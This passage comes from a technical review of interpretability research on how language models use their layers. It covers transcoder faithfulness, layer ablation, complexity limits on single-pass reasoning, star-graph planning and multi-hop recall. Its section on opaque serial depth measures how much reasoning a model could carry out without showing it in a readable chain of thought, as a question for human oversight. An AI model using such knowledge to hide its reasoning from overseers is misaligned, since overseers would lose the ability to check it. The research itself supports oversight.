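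The two designs can also suggest very different explanations. Gemma has memorised the MIT software licence, including the word "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With per-layer transcoders, this prediction depended partly on features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no such features, and its graph looked like pure memorisation.

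The researchers call this evidence indirect, since nobody knows the true computation in GPT-2 or Gemma. They accept that the cross-layer transcoder's account of the licence could be correct and that the extra steps in the per-layer transcoders could be spurious. The two sets of transcoders for Gemma also came from different teams, so other differences in training might explain part of the contrast.

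Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed that their cross-layer transcoder hides some steps. In one example, the average path length from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. None of this appeared in the cross-layer graph. They preferred the cross-layer design because its graphs were easier to read and left less of the computation to error terms.

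### A transcoder that memorises

Per-layer transcoders are not immune either, as Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, found with an even simpler network. It has a single layer and outputs the absolute value of each number it receives, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, and the transcoder developed a feature for that particular input. This solution is sparser because one feature can replace three. But the network doesn't treat the repeated input differently from any other, so the feature describes a mechanism the network doesn't have.

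We can see the difference by changing the repeated input slightly. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the network's first output falls by 0.1 and the other two stay at 1. In the transcoder, the same change makes the memorised feature less active, which lowers its contribution to all three outputs. Olah found that training the transcoder to match the network's response to small changes largely removed the memorised feature, though he describes these results as very preliminary. Text contains many repeated passages, so the same problem could well affect transcoders for language models.

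### Comparison with a known mechanism

Researchers can also try a transcoder on behaviour they already understand. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to complete the second year. In 2023 Michael Hanna and colleagues found MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on the same model to see whether it would reveal this mechanism.

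The replication only partly succeeded. The most influential features promoted larger numbers, and in ordinary text they were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. But some promoted much the same years regardless of the starting year, and one of these could raise the score of 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another feature affected the score only when the starting year was 1711, and a third favoured even numbers after odd ones. Goodfire describes the overall picture as somewhat less clean than the one from neurons.

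The very narrow features resemble entries in a lookup table, which an unfaithful transcoder might produce. A more ordinary explanation is that Goodfire chose its features from one prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined many. Using one prompt would make features that happen to matter for 1711 more likely to appear.

### Findings that skipping can explain

Skipping removes steps from a graph, so it can't explain why the Dallas graph contains a Texas step, but it could explain the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". A transcoder that merged two steps into one would produce the same direct connection as a link that Haiku memorised, and the inhibition and swap experiments don't distinguish between the two. For the same reason, a graph without intermediate steps is weak evidence that a model recalls its answer directly.

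A step in a graph can also be wrong because the transcoder has a feature that matches nothing in the model, as with the repeated input, or because the researcher grouped the features to fit an expected story. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their graphs predict the results of interventions in general. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same change in the replacement and in the model, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The Texas step and the planned rhyme are therefore convincing mainly because changing them in Haiku changed what it wrote.

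### Circuits made of neurons

Tracing circuits in a model's own neurons would avoid the problem of unfaithful transcoders, provided the circuits were small enough to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, found that these circuits need not be larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are no more special than those of the residual stream, so the team used the neurons' activations instead.

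They tested circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" and not "is" after "The parents". For each circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured m, the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full comes from the normal model and m_none from a run with all the units at their averages. If the difference is 4 in the normal model, 0 with all units averaged and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also checked that averaging the circuit itself removed the model's preference for the right verb.

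Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. With a standard method of estimating each unit's influence, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. A better method eliminated this difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results.

This seems to contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons. But they kept the most active neurons, while Arora and colleagues kept the most influential ones. The new comparison is also limited because it used autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders, and its task requires little more than tracking whether a noun is singular or plural. A circuit of 200 neurons could also be harder to interpret than one of 200 features.

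Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas case in the chat version of the same model. Their method identified 257 influential neurons, and they chose 23 of these by hand, using automatic descriptions of what each neuron responds to. The 23 neurons formed six groups that match those in Haiku, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer as expected for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing just one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

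This supports the two-step explanation without relying on a transcoder, and it shows that individual neurons can have large effects on a particular step. It is weaker evidence for concept neurons, because one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The researchers also knew Haiku's groups when they selected the 23 neurons, and the diagram leaves out the other 234. The same team's *ADAG* (2026) automates the descriptions and repeats its analyses in a larger model, Qwen3 32B.

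### Planning in newer models

Several studies have applied attribution graphs to newer models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends them to models that take images as well as text, although human experts still work out the final circuit. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used per-layer transcoders, which should be less prone to skipping steps.

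They count something as planning only if the model represents a future word, and this representation both causes the model to write that word and affects the words in between. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent Austin at the word "Texas". By this definition, that is planning only if the representation also causes the model to write "is".

The simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The largest model was right in more than 80% of the cases that required "an", while the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for the planned word were active before the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong.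 Multiplying random features didn't help.

The planned word seems to work largely through separate features that promote "a" or "an", rather than promoting the article directly. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features but held all the other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. This is good evidence of an intermediate step in a very short plan.

The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought the rhyming sound forward. When the researchers replaced the features for that sound with those for another, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of up to 60%. But the models didn't write the rest of the line to prepare for the new rhyme. With the new sound still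 injected, they were about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original line as after the one they had written for it. The larger models did seem to use some features to plan short phrases, such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

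## Removing and comparing layers: new steps or gradual refinement

Attribution graphs explain one answer at a time. To find out how a model uses its layers in general, researchers remove layers, change their order, or compare the layers of different models. They want to know whether layers carry out steps, with later layers building on the results of earlier ones, or whether each layer makes a small improvement to the same running guess, which researchers call iterative refinement.

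A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could reach "Austin" gradually or in distinct steps. If 20 layers each add 0.5 to the score for "Austin", the total is 10. Removing one layer leaves 9.5, and the order of the layers doesn't matter. But if layer 8 turns Dallas into Texas and layer 15 turns Texas into Austin, removing either layer or swapping the two would lose the answer.

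If layers carry out steps, harder problems should also need later layers, and deeper models should compute things that shallower ones can't. If layers refine a guess, a deeper model should perform much the same computation in smaller increments.

### Skipping and swapping layers

The refinement hypothesis gained support from image classifiers whose layers add to a running vector, as a transformer's do. In 2016 Andreas Veit and colleagues found that these networks still worked after losing a layer, but networks that lacked a running vector stopped working. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes the same test on a transformer, where only the first layer was crucial.

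In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. On a million tokens of ordinary text, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. In the middle layers, swapping neighbours did less harm than deleting a layer, which suggests that the exact order of these layers matters less than having all of them.

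These results do not rule out layers that perform distinct steps. If a layer were essential only for tokens that require a calculation, and those made up 5% of the total, deleting it would still leave 95% of the predictions intact. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token. They also propose that models work in four overlapping stages: joining pieces of words, building features, turning these into predictions, and sharpening the result.

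Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed many layers at once and tested the model on separate tasks. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, they skipped a block of middle layers or ran it in reverse or random order. They also ran the layers in parallel, giving each the same input and averaging the outputs. Performance generally declined gradually as they altered more layers. Reversing or shuffling the layers did less damage than skipping them, so the layers still contributed something when run out of order.

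However, the middle layers aren't copies of one another. Replacing them all with the central layer was the most damaging change, and it quickly reduced the model to guessing. Repeating one layer also pushed the internal vectors away from their usual values, which weakens this evidence that the layers have different functions.

Most of these changes hurt performance more on science exam questions and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, than on the other benchmarks. Running layers in parallel caused a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K. In one problem about the price of clothes, the altered model set up the calculation correctly but worked out 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50.

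Running the parallel layers for three rounds instead of one, feeding the averaged output of each round into the next, improved performance considerably. The best number of rounds was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers. If some layers depend on the results of others, that would explain this, since no layer can use another's result in the first round, but three rounds allow a chain of three steps.

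### Removing layers from models that do arithmetic

Engineers have used this robustness to make models more efficient. *Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* reports that running consecutive layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel pairs lowered average accuracy by only 1.5%. According to *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, some models can lose up to half their layers and, after a small amount of retraining, still answer questions nearly as well.

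In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), removing a single critical layer lowered performance on maths problems by 60% to 80%, while the largest drops on trivia questions were only 10% to 30%.

Part of the difference could come from the length of the answers. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step solution correctly only about 60% of the time, while errors have less chance to accumulate in a short trivia answer. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem by scoring only the first token of the answer to a simple sum. Removing layers near the middle still lowered accuracy substantially, so these layers matter for the arithmetic itself. This doesn't prove that they work in sequence, because a single layer could be essential if it stored a table of sums.

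### Which layers build on earlier ones

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for dependence between layers more directly. They concentrated on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, and most of their results come from only ten GSM8K problems. They first measured each layer's contribution as

‖a + m‖ / ‖h‖

where a is the output of the layer's attention heads, m is the output of its MLP, h is the residual stream before the layer, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The contribution dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is normal, because the stream gets longer as layers add to it.

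They also calculated the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream. A value near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative value that it erases existing features, and a positive value that it strengthens them. The values were negative for most layers in the first half and became positive around the middle.

But neither measure shows what a layer has computed. Suppose the stream is (10, 0), where the first number represents "a capital" and the second represents "Austin". If a layer adds (1, 0.5), its contribution is only 11% of the stream's length and has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the stream. The layer appears to be strengthening an existing feature, although it has also added the answer, "Austin". Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that new features can go unnoticed in this way, and that superposition makes the cosine similarity harder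 to interpret.

Their skipping experiments are more informative. They ran each problem normally, ran it again without one layer, and measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed. They used the largest change across tokens and problems so that they would still detect a layer that was needed only occasionally. Removing a layer from the first half strongly affected later layers. Removing one from the second half affected the layers after it much less, but affected the final predictions about as much as removing an earlier layer did. The later layers therefore seem to make important contributions that are mostly independent of one another, as we would expect if they gradually refine the prediction.

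A variation of this experiment skipped a layer only at the earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. This is partly unavoidable, since the output of layer 70 at one token can reach later tokens only through the attention heads in layers 71 to 80. The experiment also used fixed text. When a model writes its own text, late layers can have a large effect on later tokens by changing which token it writes next.

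The first half still looks compatible with ordered steps, and the same study found more specific evidence of them. When the researchers removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, they saw strong effects in a few isolated pairs of layers, not always close together. Csordás and colleagues think these pairs include mechanisms like induction heads. The models also differed. In Qwen 3 32B, layers began to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40.

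### Whether harder problems use later layers

To compare easy and hard problems, Csordás and colleagues reduced the effects of all the layers to one number, the depth score:

d = Σ_l l · e_l / Σ_l e_l

Here l is the layer's number and e_l is its average effect on later layers at future tokens. If layers 1, 2 and 3 have effects of 2, 1 and 1, the score is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1) / 4 = 1.75. If the effects are 1, 1 and 2, the score is 2.25.

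The score didn't increase with the difficulty of problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, or with the number of hops in factual questions, but there were only 20 examples at each level. An average like this can also hide a small circuit. For example, if all 80 layers have an effect of 1, the score is 40.5. If a harder problem adds 5 to layer 60's effect, the score rises only to 41.6, even though that layer's effect is now six times as large as any other's.

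Csordás and colleagues also replaced the internal vector of one token at a time with an uninformative average, to find how many layers the model needed it for. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers in a calculation with several operations mattered until about the middle of the model, though we might expect those for the last operation to matter until later layers. This shows when other positions stop getting information from the numbers, but not when the model finishes using them. The last position could collect all the numbers by the middle and then combine them in order.

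Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the layer where a model switches from building features to refining its prediction. One of their measures places the switch where the cosine similarity turns positive. Another uses the logit lens and places it where the difference from the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The table gives both for the largest model, which has 64 layers, and for a version trained to write long chains of thought:

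| Model and measure | HellaSwag (common sense) | GSM8K (school maths) | AIME24 (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, cosine | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Reasoning model, cosine | 42 | 42 | 46 |
| Base model, logit lens | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Reasoning model, logit lens | 58 | 55 | 57 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that neither harder tasks nor reasoning training makes models use more of their depth. They suggest that reasoning models do better because they write more, not because they compute more deeply for each token. Larger models had more effective layers, but the share of layers that were effective stayed fairly stable.

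The measures are too crude to rule out small differences. The switch comes slightly later for competition maths than for common sense when measured with the cosine, but slightly earlier with the logit lens. Across all the models, the effective share of layers is usually between 56% and 75% by the cosine and between 75% and 97% by the logit lens measures. One logit lens measure gave the smallest reasoning model an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K, compared with 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability.

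A harder problem also doesn't necessarily make any single token harder to predict. A model can write out more steps, and an average over its whole answer includes many easy words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between tokens. In two models with 32 layers, words such as "the" typically became the top prediction around layer 5, but nouns and verbs only around layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B gave a factual answer of three tokens, the first emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

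*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used family puzzles with one-token answers to avoid averaging over words. If Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister called Elizabeth, the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The puzzles had two to ten such links. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens began to show the right answer several layers earlier for easier puzzles. Most of the smaller models showed little difference and also did poorly on the task.

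After full retraining on the puzzles, GPT-2 and Pythia models, especially the larger ones, showed a clearer delay for harder puzzles, but they did worse on puzzles longer than those in training. Models in which only the attention heads were retrained could handle longer puzzles but showed no such delay in the logit lens. Patching experiments suggested that these models still used more layers to combine information from different tokens when the puzzles were longer.

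Models can use more depth for harder problems, but an answer that appears at a later layer doesn't prove that the model took more steps. Suppose an answer becomes readable when its score reaches 10. If every layer adds 1 on an easy puzzle and 0.5 on a hard one, the answer appears at layer 10 on the easy puzzle and layer 20 on the hard one. The model would only be refining its answer in both cases, with each layer adding weaker evidence on the hard puzzle.

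### Comparing shallow and deep models

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether deeper models compute anything new. They trained a separate linear map from each layer of a 28-layer Qwen 2.5 model to each layer of a 48-layer one, to predict the deeper model's internal vectors from the shallower model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. They conclude that the deeper model probably stretches the same computation over more layers.

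This is a good argument against the idea that the deeper model repeats the shallower one and then adds 20 layers of new computation. But two models that carry out the same steps at the same relative depths would produce the same diagonal pattern. The prediction error also covers the whole vector, so a small new result might hardly change the error. The experiment used only one pair of models.

Extra layers do seem to help. Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted performance even after they accounted for width. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer an explanation that doesn't require new steps. If many layers estimate the same thing with independent errors, averaging cancels some of the error, and doubling the number of layers halves the average squared error. They fitted an equation to about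 200 published training results and found that the part of the prediction loss due to limited depth was proportional to

1 / depth^1.2

with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent, which is consistent with the value of 1 that averaging predicts. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers also changed the internal vectors by similarly small amounts for 99.6% of tokens. Liu and colleagues accept that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

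Training seems to affect how models use their layers. The small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic used later layers for later operations. This pattern was stronger in a design that reuses the same weights at different depths. That design is similar to the looped network that could combine facts it had only seen separately. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on arithmetic did little to change how it used its layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that models given extra layers during training had higher depth scores, especially on maths, and lost more accuracy when researchers skipped their late layers.

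### Steps shared by groups of layers

Gradual refinement and ordered steps can also coexist. Suppose ten layers each contribute a tenth of the evidence that Dallas is in Texas, and the next ten each contribute a tenth of the link from Texas to Austin. Deleting one layer would weaken one step by 10%, and swapping two neighbouring layers within a group would make no difference, but the first group would still have to run before the second.

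Liu and colleagues suggest that real models may have groups like these, with averaging inside each group. They repeated the Space Needle tracing experiment in Pythia-12B and found two groups of layers that mattered. They think the earlier group retrieves information about the Space Needle and the later one extracts "Seattle". Deleting or swapping single layers would barely disturb this arrangement. Reversing the whole middle of a model would do more damage because it would put the later group first. This could be why Sun and colleagues found that reversing the layers reduced performance on maths more than on common sense.

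## How many steps fit into a single pass: theory and measurement

A model has the same number of layers however long its prompt is. If a problem needs a chain of dependent steps that grows with the prompt, a long enough version must therefore be too much for a single pass. Complexity theory makes this argument precise. The limit is looser than it first appears because a layer can work on many parts of a chain at once. Trained models often fall far short of the limit.

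### What a fixed number of layers rules out

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a circuit made of threshold gates can reproduce a single pass of a transformer. A threshold gate reads any number of bits and checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of them are 1. For example, a gate that checks for at least three 1s outputs 1 for 110011 and 0 for 100001. As the prompt gets longer, the circuit needs more gates but no more depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

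If some widely believed conjectures are true, constant-depth circuits can't solve every system of linear equations or always decide whether a given grammar generates a given string. Transformers then can't do so in a single pass either, although both problems have efficient step-by-step algorithms. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism, which makes transformers practical to train at huge scale, and suggest that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

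The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have a precision of about log n bits for a prompt of n tokens, which is enough to point to any position in the prompt (20 bits can distinguish a million positions). *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any real model uses, so this assumption now matters less than the other conditions. The result applies only to sufficiently large problems and mainly to exact solutions, so it doesn't rule out a model that solves small cases or is usually right. It also doesn't cover a model that writes out its reasoning, because each written token becomes a new input. Nor does it establish how many links a particular model can follow, so a 32-layer transformer might follow five or 500.

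### Following eight links in three rounds

Suppose a prompt lists the links A→B, B→C and so on up to H→I, and asks where eight links from A lead. Following one link at a time takes eight rounds. But suppose each letter has a position that stores where its link leads. In every round, each position looks up the letter it has stored and replaces it with whatever that letter's position stores:

| | Stored at A | Stored at E |
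|---|---|---|
| At the start | B | F |
| After round 1 | C | G |
| After round 2 | E | I |
| After round 3 | I | I |

Each round doubles the distance covered, so eight links take three rounds and 1,024 links take ten. The method does more work in total, because every position does look-ups that may not contribute to the answer. The method suits a transformer, which processes all the positions in a layer at once.

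*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) turns the idea into a theorem about a task that repeats an induction head's look-up k times. A transformer can solve it with

⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, or five layers for eight look-ups and 11 for 1,000. The paper also shows that the number of layers has to grow in proportion to log k unless the model becomes much wider, assuming a conjecture about parallel computing.

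Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, calculated how far a transformer could get with simple matching rules. In the first layer, the second token of each link picks up the first. In later layers, each position takes in everything stored at any earlier position that shares a value with it. For the chain 1→2→3→4, the prompt is "1 2 2 3 3 4 1", where the last token says where to start:

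| After layer | Stored at the token "4" | Stored at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Three layers are therefore enough for three steps. In general, the largest number of steps for L attention layers is between

2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1) / 2

which is 3 to 4 steps for three layers, 7 to 13 for four and 127 to 1,093 for eight. The lower figure applies when the prompt lists the links in order. With some other orders, a position can extend its part of the chain at both ends in the same layer, which triples its length instead of doubling it. Tian and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer that reached the predicted maximum.

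The calculation assumes that a vector can hold any number of values without mixing them up. Under these rules, the last token of a 20-layer model would have to store more than 500,000 values. Storing them all isn't necessary, though, because the construction for repeated look-ups works with a fixed width.

In both cases the prompt contains the links. Doubling seems less useful for facts stored in a model's weights, because no token in "the capital of the state containing Dallas" stands for Texas. The model has no position where it could look up the capital of Texas in advance, so it has to identify the state first, unless it has memorised the combination.

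### Opaque serial depth

Designs are hard to compare by counting layers, because a layer in one may do much more than a layer in another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a measure that avoids this problem. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can perform without producing an intermediate result that people can read, such as a token of text. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, want to know how much reasoning a model could do without revealing it in its chain of thought.

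They treat the model as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth is the number of layers of gates in the shallowest circuit of limited size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a giant table of answers would make almost any function shallow. Adding up n numbers counts as log₂ n operations, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

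Their example is a small MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output:

| Layer | Multiplying | Adding | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

The first hidden layer requires no addition because there is only one input. In the second hidden layer, each neuron does four multiplications at the same time, then needs two rounds of addition to sum the results.

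With the same method, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. They range from 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, both at the longest prompt the model accepts. The length of the prompt, T, makes little difference. For the largest model, the bound is

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

so shortening the prompt from 131,072 tokens to 1,024 lowers it only to 11,522.

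These are upper bounds because nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a network of this size. They are also a poor measure of reasoning. Adding up 4,096 products counts as 12 operations, though few people would call that 12 steps of thought. The calculation uses only the architecture, so a copy of Gemma with random weights would have the same bound as the trained model. Some studies of effective depth also suggest that a trained model might use much of its depth to refine a guess.

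The measure is more useful for comparing architectures. Depth grows with the number of layers in a standard transformer and hardly at all with the length of the text, whereas in a recurrent network it can grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more precise definition that specifies which intermediate results count as readable. A token counts if the model first learned to use it from material that people can understand, and if later training doesn't add new kinds of output or make the model treat its tokens as a different type of data. Text that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable. As a result, researchers can work out the depth before training starts, but a low figure doesn't guarantee that people can follow the model's reasoning.

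For a standard transformer with L layers, d dimensions in the residual stream and a prompt of S tokens, the new measure is roughly

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

With 32 layers, 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 tokens, this gives 2,496. Doubling the layers doubles this figure, while doubling the dimensions raises it by only 5%. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model with a written chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000. The gates in Sheffield and colleagues' analysis can do slightly more than those in Brown-Cohen and colleagues', so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

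### Planning on a star graph

To find out how many steps models actually take, researchers need problems with no shortcuts. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the links and names a target, which is the node at the end of one branch. The model must immediately name the first node on that branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model can only guess unless it traces the links between the centre and the target. The branch length sets the number of steps.

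| Model | Preparation | Most steps |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | No examples in the prompt | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Xu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's hidden chain of thought for these tests. They could not fine-tune it, so its true limit may be higher. But they credit a model with a given number of steps if it clearly beats guessing with at least one number of branches, so GPT-5.4 may still be wrong on many seven-step problems. Graph size wasn't the obstacle, because models failed on a graph of only 13 nodes with two branches of six steps but easily solved larger graphs with shorter branches.

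The small transformer failed at four steps even though its eight layers were enough to follow one link per layer. Adding more layers didn't help. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in discovering a strategy rather than executing it. They trained each model on branches of a single length and gave feedback only on the final answer, so a network that had learned to trace three links out of four would get no credit.

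Several results support this distinction. Models trained on problems with at most five steps beat chance on problems with up to eight, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did. When the training data included the intermediate steps as written text, models solved 20-step problems after 20 training updates. The researchers then gradually removed the written steps, and the small transformer learned to take six steps silently on graphs with two branches, twice as many steps as it had discovered by itself.

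The successful models seem to work backwards from the target. In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the links of the correct branch when there were three or more branches. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered wrongly, it named a later node on the correct branch in 95% of cases, as if it had started at the target and stopped too soon. Copying a partly traced path from one graph into another would be a stronger test of this strategy than these patterns in attention and errors.

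### Twenty steps in six layers

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got much further with small networks by mixing easy and hard problems. They trained a six-layer transformer on graphs of up to 41 nodes, where choosing the next node required searching one to 20 steps ahead, with each distance equally common in the training data. The network solved nearly every new problem at every distance, and Xu and colleagues cite the work as showing near-perfect planning for at least 15 steps.

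The mixture works as a curriculum. A network can first learn to solve the short problems, and longer ones then require only more rounds of the same operation. The star-graph training included no such easy cases.

A six-layer network can't search 20 steps ahead by following one link per layer. Searching from both ends at once would cover only 12 links. Saparov and colleagues therefore suspected that the network was combining paths in parallel. They changed individual attention weights to see which ones mattered, then changed the input to see what information those weights depended on. In most cases they could reconstruct an algorithm in which the position for each node stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. This resembles the method that follows eight links in three rounds. They did not find the algorithm when they applied the same analysis to an untrained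 network, so the analysis doesn't find it in every network.

The network often didn't merge the largest sets available, so its reach didn't always double from one layer to the next. Saparov and colleagues think this explains why a network trained on searches of at most 12 steps could manage 13 and 14 steps but no more. A network trained on ordinary random graphs, where long searches are rare, did poorly even at five steps.

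These results may not carry over to language models. The networks could attend to the prompt in both directions, whereas a language model's attention heads cannot attend to later tokens. Training also succeeded less often as the graphs grew, and making the networks larger did not fix this.

The mix of training problems also matters in theory. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer with L layers that has to decide whether two nodes in a graph are connected. It can handle graphs in which connected nodes are at most 3^L links apart. They proved that it learns a general method only if most of the training graphs are within that limit. Training on graphs beyond the limit leads it to learn a crude rule based on how many links each node has.

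This limit can't explain the failure on star graphs, at least if it roughly applies there. With eight layers, the limit would be 6,561 links, far more than the four that the small transformer failed on. The lack of easier problems is a better explanation. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn a form of search from a suitable curriculum, though only with its first layer fixed in advance. The paper also describes how each further layer could double the distance the model looks ahead before a move, but doesn't prove that training would produce this.

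Ordinary text also mixes easy and hard problems, so fine-tuning on a single branch length may underestimate what a language model can learn during its original training. GPT-5.4's seven steps are better evidence of that, since the model had no special training for the task.

### Newer models

Tests of newer models mostly use factual questions, such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" A model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of these two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions without a chain of thought. Under the same condition, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%.

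The three-fact limit for factual questions and the seven-step limit on star graphs measure different things. On a star graph, the model repeats one operation on links it can read in the prompt, while a factual question requires it to retrieve a different kind of fact from its weights at each step.

Models are improving quickly on these questions. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a post from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better at them than GPT-5.6 Sol. Of a selection of problems that Sol did badly on, Astra did well on some and badly on others.

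Greater depth may be part of the reason. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes claims that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that Astra is still two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best previous models. But Astra's training presumably differs from Sol's too, so we can't tell from the improvement how much the extra depth contributes.

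### Feeding hidden states back

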